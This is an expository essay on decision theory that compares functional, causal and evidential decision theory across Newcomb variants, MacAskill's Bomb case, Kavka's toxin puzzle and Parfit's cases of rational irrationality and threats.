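An FDT agent who sees the million leaves the $1,000 behind. As in the hitchhiker's case, she uses what she sees only to identify which output of her decision function she is choosing. If her output for a full box is "one box", a predictor who is 99% accurate probably foresees it and fills the box. If the predictor errs, the box is empty, and the agent follows whatever output she has for an empty box. Let *q* be the probability that she would then take both boxes. Her two expected values are:

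Output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Output "both": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

The first is larger for every *q*. Setting *q* to 1 or 0 gives the value of each of the four policies available to her.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
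| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

The FDT agent takes both boxes if she finds the million missing, because the forecast does not depend on what she would do in that situation. She therefore follows the policy in the top row. CDT and EDT agents follow the one in the third row.

### The match with the hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are open is exactly equivalent to paying the driver. The table below matches up the two cases, assuming that anyone who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000.

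| Parfit's hitchhiker | Newcomb's problem with both boxes open |
|---|---|
| The driver predicts whether she would pay on reaching town | The predictor predicts whether she would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box |
| She reaches town and pays: $999,000 | She sees the million and leaves the $1,000: $1,000,000 |
| She reaches town and refuses: $1,000,000 | She sees the million and takes both boxes: $1,001,000 |
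| The driver leaves her in the desert: $0 | She sees an empty box and takes the $1,000: $1,000 |

Every figure on the right is $1,000 higher than the corresponding figure on the left. Adding the same amount to every outcome does not change the choice under any of the three theories, so nobody can consistently pay the driver and take both boxes based on expected value alone.

Yet many people would do just that. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is partly because of the desert story's moral overtones and partly because of how the two stories are told. In the box story the reader pictures the $1,000 that the agent leaves behind, and in the desert story a death. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

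That conclusion leaves open which of the two intuitions to give up. A causal theorist can say that the box story is the cleaner test because it contains no promise and no rescuer. A defender of FDT can answer that the box story misleads in another way, because it begins with a full box. People who would take both boxes hardly ever see a full one, so the story hides what they lose by being disposed to take both, while the desert story puts that loss first.

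### One answer when the box is shut and another when it is open

Only EDT recommends one box in the closed problem and both boxes in the open one whatever the agent sees. Greene thinks this counts heavily against it. An EDT agent facing a closed box knows that it is either full or empty, that EDT would tell her to take both boxes whichever she learned, and that nothing she does now will change the chance of either. Greene asks how one box could still be the better choice. He requires a satisfactory theory to give the same recommendation in the open and closed versions of a Newcomb problem.

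CDT meets the requirement because it always recommends taking both boxes. FDT meets it if the agent sees the million, but not if she sees an empty box and the predictor is Drescher's. This exception does FDT little harm, because Greene's reasoning applies to agents who would make the same choice whatever they learned. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) cites a principle of Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that makes this explicit. Under this principle, if you can infer that one option would seem best to you whatever the full facts turned out to be, you should choose it now. The EDT agent can infer this about taking both boxes, but the FDT agent can't, because her best option depends on what is in the box.

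An evidential theorist can reply that this is the dominance argument again, and that it fails for the same reason as the student's argument against studying for her exam. A causal theorist will answer that studying helps the student pass, whereas taking only one box doesn't change what either box contains. This returns the two sides to their original disagreement.

Greene also describes an experiment that would support both of EDT's answers. The experimenter records the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, and controls only for factors that the choice gives no evidence about. With the box shut, the choice is evidence about the forecast, so the experimenter leaves the forecast uncontrolled and finds that one-boxers do better. With the box open, the experimenter compares people who saw the same contents and finds that two-boxers do better by $1,000. The experiment measures a correlation,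 not a causal effect, but this should not trouble anyone who denies that rational choice depends on causes.

### Paying not to look

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full. They find this alarming because economists usually assume that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) describe the case in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. The opaque box is already full or empty. The experimenters will show the agent its contents unless she pays them $1, and she then chooses one box or both. The predictor is good at forecasting both decisions and has put the million in the box only after predicting that the agent would end up taking one box. The EDT agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that the predictor has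 probably foreseen this. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she does not, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look.

A CDT agent would not pay even $1 for a blindfold, because she will take both boxes anyway and the blindfold cannot change what is in them. An FDT agent has no use for a blindfold either, since seeing the million would not make her take both boxes. With Drescher's predictor, looking is even worth $10 to her, because she can take the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left the other box empty.

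The evidential theorist's best reply is that the fee buys self-restraint, which Isaacs and Levinstein grant even though they are critics of EDT. The agent who pays foresees that after looking she would make a choice she now regards as worse. She would prefer to commit herself to one box, but a blindfold is the only means available. CDT agents also pay to restrain their later selves if the offer comes before the predictor has examined them. An evidential theorist can add that the economists' assumption holds only where the decision to look is no evidence about what one will see, and here it is strong evidence of an empty box. The reply still leaves the EDT agent in conflict with her later self, as she was on the road to town.

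Isaacs and Levinstein therefore think another case is a stronger objection, because no later choice depends on the information. Kidnappers toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. They then put him through two rounds, erasing his memory after the first. In each round a light flashes. It is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails, and green with 90% probability if heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. He is certain he will decide the same way every time.

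John now sees red. If he is someone who does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he is someone who pays, the lights in the two rounds are either red and red, which leaves the chance of torture at 90%, or green and red, which cancel out and leave it at 50%. He does not know which round he is in, so his confidence is between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying if he cares enough about the difference, even though paying the dollar only makes a signal less informative and he has no later self to restrain. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that their calculation depends on a disputed view of how people should revise their beliefs when they have lost track of their place in a sequence of events.

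### Bomb

The most troubling case for FDT comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulated agent chose Right, and put nothing there if it chose Left. The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her acts again.

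CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. The FDT agent takes Left. If her decision function's output were "Left", the simulated agent would almost certainly have chosen Left too, and there would be no bomb. Let *D* be how bad burning to death would be for her, in dollars. Choosing Left costs her *D* with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴, and choosing Right costs her $100. Left has the better expected value as long as *D* is less than $10²⁶. If we value her life at $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker's case, the expected cost of Left is $10⁻¹⁸.

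MacAskill holds that any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain about the state of the world and about what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. FDT already violates this principle in the open Newcomb problem, where the agent leaves $1,000 in plain view. In Bomb, the agent who follows FDT loses her life rather than $1,000. She has also gained nothing from her policy, because the predictor got her wrong, whereas the hitchhiker who pays in town has already been rescued because the driver predicted her correctly.

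A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that he doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it had an easy choice and took Left. The real agent then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and even FDT allows her to take Right, because the predictor never simulated her response to a bomb. Bomb is a problem for FDT only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb, in which case the real agent cannot tell whether she is the simulated one. If she cares only about herself, she may take Right, reasoning that Left will kill her if she is real and that her choice will not matter if she is simulated. The commenter notes that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Some of the horror at taking Left may come from a concern for oneself that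 these theories leave out.

Defenders of FDT usually reply that the situation hardly ever arises for anyone who would take Left. For each such agent who meets a bomb, about a trillion trillion others find Left empty and keep their $100. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, argued in the discussion below MacAskill's essay that we should judge a policy by its expected value before the agent has observed anything. He also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it.

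MacAskill objects that this standard would have us ignore what we learn. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice by your original beliefs, but that you should obviously have the hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by your original beliefs was to eat whichever you turned out to like. He is right about the sandwiches, because in ordinary cases the best policy from the outset is to use what you learn. That policy conflicts with your later judgment only when someone's forecast of how you would respond helps determine what you see.

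The appeal to rarity does not cover every case of this kind. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes only those who would cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no further benefit. Most FDT agents would wake up and face this choice thirty years later, so they cannot say that it almost never arises. They have to say, like the hitchhiker in town, that they are giving something up in return for something they would not otherwise have had.

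In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people known to refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls the refusal insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise that keeps FDT's recommendations but explains them as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. A causal theorist could accept much of this, since on this view the act itself is still bad for the person who performs it.

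### When two processes compute the same function

The argument so far assumes that the simulated agent computes the same function as the real one. MacAskill denies that there is any fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means what it means here, but the same sums as ours, in different notation, if people there use the sign for positive numbers. MacAskill thinks that which function it computes depends on how somebody interprets its display, not just on the machine itself. If so, whether the predictor ran the agent's decision function is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT has no definite recommendation even in Newcomb's problem.

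A looser test for sameness creates the opposite problem. If two processes count as computing the same function whenever some mapping connects their states, an agent's decision function might match part of the American economy by coincidence. She would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

MacAskill also objects that many predictors do not model anyone's reasoning. For example, a predictor might consider only where the agent comes from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The natural reading of FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. But many people who favor one box do so because the predictor is reliable, whatever her method. There are also cases in between, such as a predictor who barely understands the signs she reads. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in how the predictor works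 could reverse what the agent ought to do. Any rule that picks the larger of two numbers switches suddenly when one overtakes the other, so a sudden switch is not in itself a fault. But FDT has no way to calculate where the switch occurs.

Schwarz doubts that anyone can make sense of the impossible suppositions FDT requires. In a proof by contradiction, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million. He wonders why the agent does not instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is at least possible. Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar repair, in which the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that her function had a certain output. He argues that this turns FDT into a version of EDT, because the output could also be evidence about a gene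 or a lesion, and FDT is supposed to ignore such evidence.

### Pragmatic FDT

In 2026, a decision theorist proposed pragmatic FDT in response to these objections. Under this proposal, an agent acts on an equivalence only if she can construct it by translating the inputs and outputs of her own decision process into those of some process in the world. She doesn't have to settle whether the two processes are really the same. The two calculators are easy to translate, since adding or removing a minus sign turns each one's answers into the other's. The translation only needs to cover the behavior that matters for the decision.

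The agent first works out what CDT recommends and what result she can expect from it. She then looks for processes that are probably equivalent to her own decision-making. She can use ordinary methods for this, such as comparing computer code, testing both processes on many inputs or checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. For each candidate process, she works out which choice would be best if it matched hers, and weights the expected result by the probability that it does. If the highest weighted result is better than what she expects from CDT, she makes the corresponding choice. Otherwise, she follows CDT.

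Suppose the agent in the closed Newcomb problem expects an empty box unless the predictor's process matches hers. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000, and taking one is worth $1,000,000 times the probability of a match, so she takes one box if that probability is above 0.001. If the predictor looks only at her nationality or her genes, her choice does not determine either of them, so she cannot construct an equivalence and takes both boxes.

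The recommendation therefore depends on the predictor's method, as MacAskill complained, but there is now a stated reason for this. The agent will usually take both boxes if the predictor is a perceptive person who relies on instinct, but she takes one if the predictor simulates her. If she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box inside it and both boxes outside it.

A drawback of this precision is that two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding equivalences. It is also less obvious than under the original theory that the hitchhiker should pay her driver, since he is a perceptive person who reads faces. Under the proposal, she should look for an output within her power that he will detect, such as becoming truly willing to pay by dwelling on her gratitude.

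Under pragmatic FDT, the agent in Bomb still takes Left, because a simulation is among the easiest equivalences to construct. Its proponent accepts this and compares her to a company that refuses to pay criminals who encrypt its data. If refusals are costly to the criminals, they attack only companies that they expect to pay. They sometimes misjudge a company that refuses, and it loses its data. The company accepts that risk because its policy keeps most attackers away. A real company may also have future attackers to deter, whereas MacAskill's agent is alone in the universe. Her only reason to take Left is a wrong forecast that the predictor made long ago.

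## The toxin puzzle: being paid for an intention

The driver who rescues Parfit's hitchhiker cares about her willingness to pay only as a sign that she will pay him. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a man who pays for an intention itself and does not care whether it is carried out.

### The offer and the attempts to win it

An eccentric billionaire shows the agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but would not endanger her life or do lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and she has no doubt that it works. If she has the intention, the money will reach her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, hours before the time for drinking. She is then free to change her mind and not drink the toxin.

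She signs, expecting to take the million and leave the vial alone. Then she realises that if she still expects this at midnight, she will not be intending to drink. She wonders whether she will have to drink after all, which would be well worth it for a million dollars. But drinking can't be necessary, because by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not. She therefore decides to intend tonight to drink and to change her mind after midnight. This fails too, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink, and at most intends to form that intention.

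Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she give herself a separate reason to drink. She could promise someone who would never release her from the promise, or sign away everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she does not drink. She could also hire a hitman to kill her if she does not drink. Her daughter, a lawyer, has read the contract and says that it forbids all such outside incentives. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging to forget the relevant facts.

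The agent then remembers Newcomb's problem. If every earlier recipient of the offer who drank won the million, and no one else did, she might persuade herself that drinking is necessary, even though the prize is decided before she drinks. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has received the offer before. Kavka adds that the nephew might instead find that past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and keeps muttering that she will drink the toxin.

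### Kavka's two conclusions

Kavka concluded, first, that people cannot intend whatever they want, just as they cannot believe whatever they want, because reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, such as its good consequences. The agent will have no reason to drink and a very good reason not to. If an intention were instead a command to oneself, the agent could simply give the command at midnight.

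Kavka also concluded that a person can have reason to intend an act without having reason to perform it. The million-dollar prize gives the agent a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. We usually judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act is rational, and here these standards conflict. Kavka held that the agent must give up rational action, rational intention or some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can win without drinking.

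Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, made the conflict precise with a decision tree in which forming an intention is itself a move. The agent first chooses whether to form the intention to drink and, if she forms it, later chooses whether to drink. They require a plan to have the highest payoff and to be consistent, meaning that anyone who plans to form an intention must also plan to carry it out. No plan meets both requirements, because the plan with the highest payoff is to form the intention and then not drink. They proved that some set of payoffs produces the same conflict whenever someone can choose to form an intention and will later have an alternative to carrying it out.

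### Whether a rational intention makes drinking rational

Some philosophers think that the agent can win because drinking the toxin would be rational. Levy (2009) describes and rejects this view in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. Its defenders agree with Kavka that nobody can intend to do what she believes she will have no good reason to do, and that drinking will bring the agent no benefit. But they think a past event can also provide a reason to act. For example, a person may have reason to keep a promise because she made it, even if keeping it does her no good. On the rationalist view, if it was rational for the agent to form the intention, and everything has turned out as she expected, then she has good reason to carry it out. Normally an intention is rational because the intended act is, but on this view the act is rational because the intention was.

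One argument for this view treats the intention as a promise to oneself. Levy replies that breaking such a promise would wrong nobody, since the agent made it only to get rich and her past self already has what she wanted. At most, she has a practical reason to stick to a plan that served her interests, but by the afternoon leaving the vial alone serves them better. Kavka also noticed that the person who makes a promise to herself can release herself from it at any time, so it can help only the unusual people who take pride in never doing so.

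The blog post *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests a related method, which the psychologist George Ainslie called private side bets. The agent might stake her confidence in her resolutions on whether she drinks. If losing that confidence would be worse for her than a day's illness, even CDT would recommend drinking to keep it. Levy's reply does not apply to this method, because the agent's reason to drink depends on the effects of drinking. However, the method changes the problem in the same way as giving the hitchhiker a strong sense of guilt, and it works only for people who care enough about keeping their resolutions.

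David Gauthier argues that we should judge whole courses of action rather than single acts. He developed the argument in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) for a farmer who must sincerely assure his neighbour of future help, but it applies directly to the toxin puzzle. An agent who intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it ends up $1,000,000 richer after a day's illness, which is better than doing neither. Forming the intention and then not drinking would be better still. This could happen, but she cannot choose it as a course, because she would have to plan not to carry out the intention, and then she would not have the intention. Drinking is therefore part of the best course she can choose.

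Gauthier considers the objection that this is a reason to drink but loses its force once the money has arrived. He answers that if the agent knows tonight that the reason will rightly lose its force tomorrow, she will expect not to drink and so cannot intend to. To form the intention, she has to accept tonight that the reason will still outweigh the illness tomorrow afternoon. On his view, she should reconsider only if carrying out the plan would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Drinking would not, because she would have a million dollars and only one day of illness.

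Levy objects that Gauthier applies his own standard unevenly. Gauthier calls the course rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative course. By the same standard, drinking is irrational because it has a worse outcome than not drinking. Levy thinks a rational course can contain an irrational act. He grants that the agent would benefit from believing that a rational course makes each of its parts rational, but this benefit does not make the belief true.

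Gauthier would need to say that reasons for acting differ from evidence in this respect. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier holds that the correct way to deliberate is whichever way makes one's life go best. If so, the fact that a way of deliberating wins the million does count in its favour. Gauthier's argument succeeds only with people who already accept this premise about deliberation, and Levy's objection fails against them.

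Greene identifies a further gap that remains even if we accept the premise. Gauthier tells us to carry out a plan if following it was best at some earlier time, but he does not say which time. Before midnight, the agent's best plan includes drinking the toxin the next afternoon. At 11 a.m. the next day, still before she is due to drink it, the money is in her account and her best plan is to pour the toxin away.

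### When to reconsider a plan

Michael Bratman rejects Gauthier's test but agrees that rational people do not reconsider their plans whenever their preferences change. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) starts from the fact that people settle on partial plans, fill in the details over time, and use the plans to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. People could not use plans this way if they dropped them at the first temptation.

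As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman wanted to avoid two simpler views, resolution and sophistication. Under resolution, people stick to their plans, which Bratman thinks leaves too little room for changing one's mind after re-evaluating the options. Under sophistication, people follow their current evaluation at every point. He thinks this view cannot explain why someone should sometimes keep to a plan despite preferring something else when the time comes.

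He proposed two conditions instead, which Rudy-Hiller (2019) summarises in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* First, someone who forms an intention by deliberating must expect that carrying it out will be rational. Second, she must not expect that, once the plan is complete, she will regret having followed through. Suppose a woman plans to have only one drink at dinner and then wants a second. If she knows she will be glad tomorrow that she stopped at one, she should keep to her plan. An agent who drinks the toxin, however, can expect to regret it afterwards, since the money was hers either way. She should therefore drop the plan in the afternoon, and because she can foresee this at midnight, she cannot rationally form the intention to drink it.

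Bratman and Gauthier disagree about what to compare with drinking. Gauthier compares it with never having made the plan, which would have left the agent without the million. Bratman compares it with abandoning the plan at the last moment, when she already has the million. Bratman's comparison seems closer to the choice she faces in the afternoon, because she can still leave the vial alone but cannot undo last night's intention. It also handles the dinner and the toxin with a single test, whereas Gauthier's argument depends on the claim that she cannot choose the most profitable sequence of events.

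### Someone who could win

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, tested Kavka's first conclusion by describing a man, Ted, who could earn the million. Mele made the terms stricter by requiring the winner to be convinced at midnight that he will have no reason to drink. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any nonfatal toxin near him. If Ted doesn't drink it intentionally, the genius will get him to drink it by accident or in his sleep. Ted also never loses an intention unless he has a reason to give it up.

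When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted realizes that he is going to drink the toxin anyway. He has no reason to drink it, but the million dollars gives him a reason to intend to, and he has nothing to lose. He decides to stir it into a milkshake just after noon. He knows that he will have no reason to change his mind the next day, because doing so would not spare him the illness.

If Ted can do this, intentions do not always rest on reasons for the intended act. Mele offers a different explanation of why the rest of us would fail. We know we will have no reason to drink, so we are sure we will not even try, and nobody can intend to do what she is sure she will not try to do. Ted lacks this certainty. Mele thinks it was rational for Ted to form the intention. By the afternoon, Ted has no reason to keep or drop it, so having it then is neither rational nor irrational.

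Rudy-Hiller accepts that Ted can win but thinks that Mele's explanation is incomplete. He also denies that the obstacle is the reward for intending, because people sometimes form intentions for the sake of having them. For example, someone may decide now between two equally good plans so that she can stop deliberating and get on with her work. In his own explanation, he distinguishes reasons that justify an act from motivating reasons, which explain what moved someone to do it. A weak-willed person can intend to do something that she knows is unjustified. But he argues that nobody can intend an act while believing that she will have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. Most people would have no such motive for drinking the toxin.

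According to Rudy-Hiller, Ted's motive is the intention itself, together with the fact that he has no reason to revoke it. This is the least convincing part of the account. Mele had pointed out that "because I intended to" usually shows only that an act was no accident, not why someone did it. If an intention can be its own motive, an ordinary agent might also hope to drink only because she intended to. Rudy-Hiller can reply that she, unlike Ted, would have an excellent reason to revoke her intention. But then the important difference is that Ted can count on his intention to last, which is close to Mele's explanation that Ted does not expect to give up without trying.

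Rudy-Hiller is more successful in defending Ted against another doubt, that nobody can intend what is going to happen anyway. He imagines Laura, who has Tourette syndrome and feels that within a minute she will start cursing involuntarily during a philosophy talk. To gain some sense of control, she decides to curse now, and does. She intends to do something she could not have avoided, even though her case involves no evil genius.

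### Replacing the scanner with a predictor

The toxin puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, and *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem* treats them as two examples of the same kind of paradox, in which a rational person reasons her way to an impasse. But the prize depends on different things in the two problems. Kavka's scanner detects a state of mind at midnight, while a predictor would use that state of mind, if at all, only as evidence of what the agent will do in the afternoon. Some people would therefore win the million under one arrangement and not the other. This distinction is behind Greene's view that being transparent means being predictable.

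| | Scanner pays? | Predictor, if correct, pays? |
|---|---|---|
| She sincerely intends to drink at midnight but changes her mind at breakfast | Yes | No |
| She has no intention at midnight but decides at breakfast to drink, and does | No | Yes |
| Ted, if he forms no intention and drinks in his sleep | No | Yes |

Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000. If the billionaire paid her only for drinking, CDT, EDT and FDT would all recommend drinking. *The Toxin Puzzle* (1998), a later chapter with the same title as Kavka's article, considers this easier case. Now suppose that a predictor with 99% accuracy forecasts at midnight whether she would drink the toxin if she found the million in her account, and the billionaire pays if the forecast is that she would. If she finds no money, she leaves the vial alone. Before the forecast, a disposition to drink is worth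 $989,010 and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000. The hitchhiker's two dispositions have the same values when the driver is 99% accurate.

Finding the money corresponds to arriving in town, and drinking the toxin corresponds to paying the driver. So CDT and EDT agents who find the money refuse to drink, but the FDT agent drinks.

If the agent cannot check her account until it is too late to drink, the case becomes a closed Newcomb problem. The predictor now forecasts whether she will drink when she doesn't know if she has been paid. Under EDT, drinking is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $989,000 and refusing is worth $10,000, so the EDT agent drinks. The FDT agent also drinks. The CDT agent still refuses, because drinking cannot affect the forecast.

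Hiding the account would not have this effect on an EDT agent who faced the scanner. If she clearly remembers what she intended at midnight, she already knows what the scanner found, so drinking would give her no further evidence. This is the same reasoning as the tickle defence, with a remembered intention in place of a felt craving. She has no such access to a predictor's forecast, so her act is still evidence of what it was.

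The scanner detects an intention instead of predicting a choice, so an FDT agent's choice in the afternoon can affect whether she is paid only if it affects what she can intend at midnight. Let *p* be the chance that the scanner finds the intention if her decision function outputs "drink" for the afternoon, and *q* the chance if it outputs "refuse". Suppose she learns her balance first and drinks only if she has been paid. The condition is then the same as for the hitchhiker, and FDT recommends drinking when *p* is more than about 1.001 times *q*.

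Suppose she foresees her choices accurately and, like Kavka's agent, cannot intend what she foresees she will not do. Then *q* is close to zero, and she should drink if being a drinker gives her any real chance of forming the intention. But a fickle person might be able to sincerely intend at midnight to drink, whatever she decides the next day. For her, *p* equals *q*, and under FDT she should refuse.

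| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, account visible | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on *p* and *q* |
| Scanner, account hidden | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on *p* and *q* |
| Predictor, account visible | Refuse | Refuse | Drink |
| Predictor, account hidden | Refuse | Drink | Drink |

CDT always gives the same advice about drinking, but its advice about forming the intention depends on whether the billionaire uses a scanner or a predictor. With the scanner, a sincere intention that lasts only a few seconds around midnight causes the billionaire to pay $1,000,000, so a CDT agent should form one if she can. With the predictor, such an intention gains her nothing unless it makes the predictor more likely to forecast that she will drink.

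The case of the fickle person also shows how FDT differs from Gauthier's theory, although both often recommend drinking. Once she has rationally formed the intention to drink and been paid as expected, Gauthier's test gives her no reason to reconsider, so she should drink. Under FDT, she may pour the toxin away, because her chance of being paid did not depend on whether she would drink it.

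## Deceiving oneself in order to be believed

The contract in Kavka's toxin puzzle forbids the agent from hiring a hypnotist. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a world in which nearly everyone would have reason to hire one, because others would trust them only if they changed their own beliefs about what is rational.

### A world of perfect lie detectors

Parfit begins with agreements in which each person promises to do his share if the others promise too. All of them do better if everyone keeps the promise than if nobody does, but each would gain by breaking it. Nobody will make such an agreement with a man they know to be never self-denying. Parfit notes that this man would gain by becoming trustworthy, but could gain more by only seeming trustworthy, keeping the promises that people can check and secretly breaking others. To rule this out, Parfit supposes that cheap and accurate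 lie detectors have made everyone transparent. A man can then seem trustworthy only by being trustworthy, and the Self-interest Theory implies that he should make himself so.

He may have to change his beliefs to do it. Anyone who accepts the Self-interest Theory thinks it irrational to keep a promise when doing so would be worse for him overall. Parfit assumes, for the sake of argument, that people cannot bring themselves to do what they consider irrational, or at least that nobody would trust them to do it. The man then has to accept a revised theory on which acting against his own interests is still irrational, except when he is keeping a promise.

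People cannot adopt a belief just because it would benefit them, so the man needs the hypnotist to give him his belief about promises. Parfit compares him to a fatally ill patient who pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. If the patient remembers the treatment, he knows why he feels so sure, and he stops believing that he is healthy. Likewise, if the man remembers buying his belief, he knows that he acquired it for profit and not because of any argument. The hypnotist must therefore make him forget the transaction.

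Some people think that if the Self-interest Theory recommends this belief, the belief must be correct. This would be important because it would show that keeping promises is rational even for someone who began by caring only about his own interests. Parfit allows that there may be other good arguments for keeping costly promises, but he rejects this one. If the Self-interest Theory is true, the belief is false because it conflicts with the theory, and if the theory is false, its recommendations cannot support the belief. Some people Parfit knew were not convinced, so he gave two more objections, one based on a case about threats and the other on what a false theory can support. Both are easier to follow after his earlier case about a robbery.

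### The drug and the armed robber

Parfit takes the robbery case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who cannot arrive for fifteen minutes. He threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens his safe within five minutes. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The owner drinks a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the owner begs him to go on. Because threats no longer have any effect, the robber can only flee.

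Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*. It was rational to take the drug, even though the owner's behavior under its influence is irrational. Parfit uses the case to reject a principle he labels G1:

**G1.** If it is rational to give yourself a motive, and would be irrational to rid yourself of it, then it cannot be irrational to act on it.

The most memorable parts of the story are not the best evidence against G1. When the owner begs for more torture, he helps convince the robber that threats are useless, so begging may be the best thing he could do. The case is more convincing if we develop a risk Parfit mentions in passing, that the drugged man will harm himself or his children. Suppose he burns his hand on the stove while the robber is in another room. This does no good, yet it would be irrational for him to sober up before the robber leaves.

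A defender of G1 might reply that such a man, like a sleepwalker, does not act for reasons, so his acts are neither rational nor irrational. But a milder drug could leave him able to reason and give him a strong desire to hurt himself. He would then burn his hand for a very bad reason. I see no good way to defend G1 against this version.

Without G1, Parfit can say that Kate, the writer who overworks because she cares so much about her books, acts irrationally but is not an irrational person. Overworking is irrational because it makes her less happy, but caring less would be worse for her. Some would object that no theory can demand the impossible, and Kate cannot both have the best motives and always act rationally. Parfit answers that the owner of the gold is in the same position on any plausible theory, since he acts irrationally if he leaves the drug in its bottle and also after he drinks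 it.

### The slave and the coconut

The robbery concerns a motive. Parfit uses threats to test whether a useful *belief* about rationality can justify an act. In his sense, a person makes a threat when he says that he will do something worse for both parties unless the other complies. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out his threats, and a *threat-ignorer* always ignores other people's, no matter how bad the consequences for himself.

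Two transparent people who are never self-denying share a desert island. One of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and by threatening to set it off he makes the other man his slave. He must leave the slave a life worth living, or the slave would have no reason to obey. Killing the master would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. We again assume that this requires him to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. His master will see the change and stop making threats, since he would have to carry out any that the slave ignored.

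Suppose that freedom is worth 100 to the slave, slavery 10 and death 0, and that there is a 1% chance that the master will threaten him anyway. Becoming a threat-ignorer then has an expected value of 99, compared with 10 for remaining a slave, so he should clearly change.

He does so, and both men are unlucky. The master forgets for a moment that his former slave now ignores threats, and demands a coconut on pain of death. The other man refuses, as he now believes he should, and the master blows them both up. Handing over the coconut would have been worth at least 10, even if it had led straight back to slavery. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the belief but irrational to act on it, so we should reject a second principle:

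**G2.** If it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives the best defence of G2 in an endnote. The belief that one should ignore threats was useful only until the master made one. After that, according to the Self-interest Theory, it would be rational to lose the belief. A defender could therefore restrict G2 to beliefs that it is still rational to give oneself at the time of the act, and the coconut example would not refute this version. Parfit replies that the restricted principle does not support keeping costly promises either. By the time a man has to keep such a promise, the belief that got him into the agreement may no longer be useful to him. Once the stranded driver is home, for example, he would do best to have a hypnotist remove it.

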